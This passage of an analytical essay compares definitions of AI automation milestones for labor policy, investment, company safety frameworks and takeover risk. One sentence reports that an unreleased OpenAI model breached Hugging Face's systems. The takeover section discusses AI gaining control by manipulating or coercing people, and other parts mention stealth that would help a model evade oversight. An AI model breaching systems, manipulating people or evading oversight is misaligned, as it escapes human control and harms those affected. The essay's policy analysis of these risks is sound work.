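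This is some evidence against the view that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's usefulness, since even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay. It is weaker evidence for Lifland's early date, because a law firm that buys an AI assistant for each of its lawyers adds to AI companies' revenue even if the AI couldn't do any lawyer's whole job.

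## Which definition suits which decision

A definition of automation is relevant to a decision if the best action depends on the forecast made under it. The decision might be whether a government should provide income support or whether an AI company should stop a training run. A definition can be precise and easy to forecast but irrelevant to either decision.

Suppose an income support program costs a government 1 unit of money and averts a loss of 10 units if mass displacement occurs. The program is worthwhile if mass displacement is more than 10 percent likely. Two advisers agree that AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to do most office work within ten years, and that mass displacement won't happen unless it can. They disagree about how likely mass displacement is if AI can do the work.

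| Chance of displacement if AI can do the work | Overall chance of displacement | Expected loss averted | Worth the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | No |
| 60% | 30% | 3 | Yes |

The advisers have the same capability forecast but should give opposite advice, so a date for capability isn't enough to decide on the program. For the adviser who says 10 percent, the program would just break even if AI were certain to become able to do the work. The adviser who says 60 percent should support it unless the chance of capability is below about 17 percent. They would learn more from discussing what firms will do with capable AI than from another survey about when it will arrive.

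### Checks, warning and real thresholds

A relevant definition is still of little use if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. OpenAI's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" fails for this reason. The definition also has to measure the same thing over time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a proposal to track the share of open software problems on GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can fix one type of problem, people will use it for all problems of that type, leaving open only the ones it can't fix. The measure could therefore stay flat while AI improved.

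The definition must also give enough warning. If the income support program takes three years to build and displacement shows up in official statistics a year after it begins, a government that waits for the statistics will have the program ready four years after displacement begins. It should base its forecast on displacement but act on an earlier sign, such as a fall in hiring. Earlier signs produce more false alarms, but with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, the government breaks even at nine false alarms for every real one.

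A definition's threshold should fall where the effects of automation change. Machines that can do 80 percent of an occupation's tasks may affect employers no differently from machines that can do 79 percent. When machines can do the last task, the employer no longer needs anyone in the job, so that is a better place for the threshold, although it gives workers hardly any warning.

### Labor policy

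Governments that want to protect workers need forecasts of displacement and wages, and forecasts of AI capability are a poor substitute. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. A program that started when AI reached that level would have been supporting translators for years, even though job losses have not been widespread and may never be. Translators' pay may still have fallen, though, so stable employment doesn't mean they are doing well.

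Displacement and falling wages call for different programs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI mainly lowers cognitive workers' pay if wages adjust quickly, and mainly raises their unemployment if wages adjust slowly. Unemployment benefits would do almost nothing for workers in the first case, who would need something like wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay.

Some lawmakers are trying to measure displacement by asking employers about it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing advance notice of a large layoff whether automation or AI was a reason. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report quarterly on layoffs caused substantially by AI and on jobs they left unfilled because of it.

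These rules define a job lost to AI differently. Suppose a call center with 500 employees starts using AI to answer calls. It dismisses 40 people and doesn't replace 60 who quit. It cuts the hours of another 100 by a fifth, the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs. It also ends a contract with an agency whose 30 workers took calls at busy times, and hires 10 people to supervise the AI.

| What counts | Jobs lost to AI |
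|---|---|
| Layoffs | 40 |
| Layoffs and unfilled jobs | 100 |
| The same, plus reduced hours | 120 |
| The same, plus the agency's workers | 150 |
| The same, minus new jobs supervising AI | 140 |

New York's question can capture at most the 40 layoffs, and might miss even those if they are too few to require a notice. The Senate bill would capture 100. The difference matters because young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen mostly through weaker hiring, not layoffs.

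All the figures in the table assume that AI was the cause. If the call center was also losing customers and would have cut 50 jobs anyway, AI accounts for only 90 of the 140. Nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without AI, and the company has reasons to prefer one answer. Narayanan reports that in every case of AI-related layoffs in software that he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it more convenient to blame AI. This is a good reason to distrust companies' explanations, but it doesn't show that AI was irrelevant, since a company short of money is especially likely to look for work it can automate.

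Reports from employers are therefore most useful alongside payroll records, which show hiring, hours and pay however the company explains them. A government can also avoid having to decide the cause of every dismissal if its program pays anyone whose job disappears, rather than only people who lost their jobs to AI, though this will cost more.

### Investment and public budgets

Investors usually need to know when customers will pay for AI. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center whose chips last five years, and the center earns $4 billion a year after running costs when it is fully used. If customers use all of it from the start, it earns $20 billion. If AI has the same abilities but the center stands idle for three years while firms work out how to use them, it earns $8 billion, which is $2 billion less than the company spent.

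Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, make the most developed case for watching adoption. They divide AI's path into the economy into four stages:

1. Capabilities: models get better, for instance at writing code.
2. Products: companies turn those abilities into something workers can use, such as a coding agent.
3. Early adoption: people try the products and learn which ways of using them work.
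4. Adaptation: organizations, training and laws change to take full advantage of them.

They expect the last stage to take decades, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started, even in software. His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, which brought little benefit. It took about forty years to develop factories arranged around the assembly line, with power available wherever a worker needed it.

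Businesses may benefit from AI sooner than factories benefited from electricity. A factory needed new machinery and often a new building to use electricity well, while a law firm can use AI on the computers it already has. But reorganizing who does what, and who is responsible for mistakes, could still be slow. On this view, an investor shouldn't treat impressive capabilities as a sign that large profits are close, at least outside the companies that sell AI.

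Narayanan also thinks low adoption may be evidence about AI itself, because people who struggle to deploy it may know of limitations that its developers don't. For example, one agent might succeed every time on 70 of a firm's 100 tasks, while another fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on all of them. Both are 70 percent accurate, but the firm can hand over 70 tasks to the first agent and perhaps none to the second. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

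Adoption is a less useful guide when it changes abruptly. In the O-ring example, the firm used no AI until the price fell far enough, then automated two tasks at once. An investor who waited for adoption data would have missed the change, so reliability and price are better early signs.

For public budgets, growth matters more directly than adoption, but the labor share matters too, because governments often tax wages more heavily than other income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher than without AI, but the labor share is 45.2 percent instead of 60 percent. Total wages are then 1.324 × 45.2, or about 60 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway.

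If the government taxes wages at 30 percent and other income at 15 percent, its revenue rises by about 20 percent. If it taxes only wages, its revenue doesn't rise, and higher unemployment adds to its spending. A finance ministry that budgeted from a GDP forecast alone could make a serious mistake.

### Thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to precautions once their models can automate enough AI research. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an early threshold called High and a later one called Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. The table gives Google DeepMind's threshold for full automation in its 2025 wording.

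| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | An outside review of its risk report, if the public version omits important information |
| OpenAI (High) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
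| OpenAI (Critical) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost | A safety case, meaning a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, before external launch or large-scale internal use |

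Anthropic's threshold also comes with plans for much stronger security and for logs of all critical AI development. The company recommends that every developer at this stage protect its models even against the most capable states, but doesn't promise to do so if others don't. It commits to delaying development as needed if it has a model that meets the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one.

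Anthropic's threshold covers the case where the pace of progress doubles without AI replacing everyone, and the case where AI can replace everyone, but at five times the cost and without speeding up progress. The company defines doubling as fitting two years of normal progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally amount to a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't count unless it also doubled the pace of progress.

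OpenAI's speed test is stricter than Anthropic's. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's test for Critical, assuming both companies used the same baseline. The same speedup could therefore trigger an outside review at Anthropic without triggering a halt at OpenAI. Stricter tests also give less warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make fifteen months of progress, measured at its 2024 pace, before it could confirm that it had met the test. For that reason, it also treats a superhuman research agent as a leading indicator.

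That indicator is hard to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI never explains what would count as a superhuman research scientist. It also points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The second objection is more serious, because a vague threshold does less harm when someone with no stake in the result applies it.

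Anthropic has a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That seems sensible when nobody can measure the threshold well. Under the current policy, Anthropic must also judge whether a doubling came from automation or from more staff and computing power. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they ask employers why they cut jobs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

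OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error, on its most advanced models. Such a rule applies regardless of how much research AI has automated, so nobody has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. But it also burdens runs that pose little risk.

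In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in some areas, called "tracked capability levels", to warn of less extreme risks sooner (update to Google DeepMind, 2025). One covers stealth and situational awareness, which would help a model evade oversight.

### Takeover risk

Cotra chose a self-sufficient AI population as her milestone to help decide how to prepare for AI that might try to take over the world. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that reaching this milestone would really change the danger, because AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run power plants and chip factories would destroy itself too. That obstacle would disappear once AI could maintain and expand those facilities alone.

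The milestone also exposes real disagreement. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts Cotra's definition but gives a median of about 50 years, while Cotra forecasts that the milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten. Lee puts the chance of reaching it within 20 years below 10 percent. Since both are forecasting the same event, the gap of at least 40 years reflects different beliefs about the world.

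Much of the gap concerns robots. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited mostly by their software, while Lee thinks their hands and durability are also far from good enough. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough, with perhaps thousands of people helping, so doubling could be fast enough for her forecast. Lee thinks tens of millions of people might still be necessary, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread around the world and each could need somebody to do the 1 percent of work that robots can't.

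Robots that wear out quickly would also change the result. If each lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working in the tenth year. Lee adds that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory isn't in any textbook, so AI might struggle to take over even with enough robots. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and that more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

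Cotra concedes to Lee that self-sufficiency is "a pretty late milestone" and that weaker milestones will probably be more relevant to policy. AI could gain control while still depending on people, by manipulating or coercing them into doing the physical work. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. A government that waited for AI to become self-sufficient before acting could therefore be too late to prevent a takeover.

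A better warning sign would be how many people AI still needs and how much expertise they must have. If AI needed 10 million people one year and 100,000 a few years later, governments would have time to react. Cotra's six milestones for AI research and production, which begin when AI can make some progress alone, can also give earlier signs.

### Harm before full automation

Full automation is a poor guide to other dangers as well. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much warning there will be, and Cotra attributes part of the disagreement to their asking different questions. The date of full automation depends on the slowest adopters, such as heavily regulated hospitals, but the first catastrophe could come by the fastest route to serious harm, and criminals don't need a regulator's approval. An AI that could help an amateur make smallpox would be dangerous even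 if most nurses still had their jobs.

Narayanan agrees that the world will face massive risks before full automation, but notes that many of them, including pandemics, exist without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds. He would rather screen orders for dangerous biological materials than pause AI development. He could support some form of pause if a trial showed that AI let high school students make smallpox and if pausing would keep that ability from attackers. Either way, the relevant measure is how much AI helps an attacker, which forecasts of jobs or growth don't provide.

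He also asks people who want drastic measures to propose something that governments can observe continuously in the real world. Without it, he argues, their case has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. His request is fair, but adoption in the wider economy wouldn't satisfy it if Cotra is right. She worries that AI companies will use their best systems mainly for their own research, so that the rest of the economy changes little until very late. A government that tracked how many law firms use AI would then miss the changes inside AI companies.

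Cotra suggests watching how AI companies use AI internally, including whether they let it lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. Narayanan says rapid growth in such delegation would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Although their expectations are very different, they agree on a measure that could show which of them is right. Governments would probably have to require companies to disclose this information.

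### One milestone or several

There is a good case for agreeing on a single milestone. FutureSearch's fifteen forecasters had different events in mind, so its tracker couldn't show how much they disagreed. If everyone forecast the same event, their dates would be comparable and they would build a track record. A shared threshold would also make it harder for a company to choose a definition that its own models don't meet.

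But a single milestone can't serve all of these decisions. A labor ministry would learn little from the date of self-sufficient AI, since millions of people could lose their jobs decades earlier or keep them for decades afterward. There is also pressure to weaken the definition of a popular milestone. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down", and recommends different milestones for different purposes.

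Narayanan argues that self-improvement, AGI in its two common senses (humanlike intelligence and the ability to do economically valuable work) and superintelligence are separate dimensions of progress. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get closer. In his view, none of them implies the others. For example, AI that improved its own speed might be no more creative, and a brilliant medical AI would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He is right that reaching one doesn't guarantee the others, but it could still make them much more likely, and people who plan for AI need an estimate of how much more likely.

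Asking the same forecasters about several linked milestones would keep most of the advantages of using a single shared milestone. They could give the chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, then the chance that firms will use it for most of that work if it can, and then the chance of mass displacement if they do. The labor ministry could multiply all three numbers, while an investor could multiply only the first two. The main drawback is the time this takes forecasters, and few of the experts invited to Karger and colleagues' long survey finished it.
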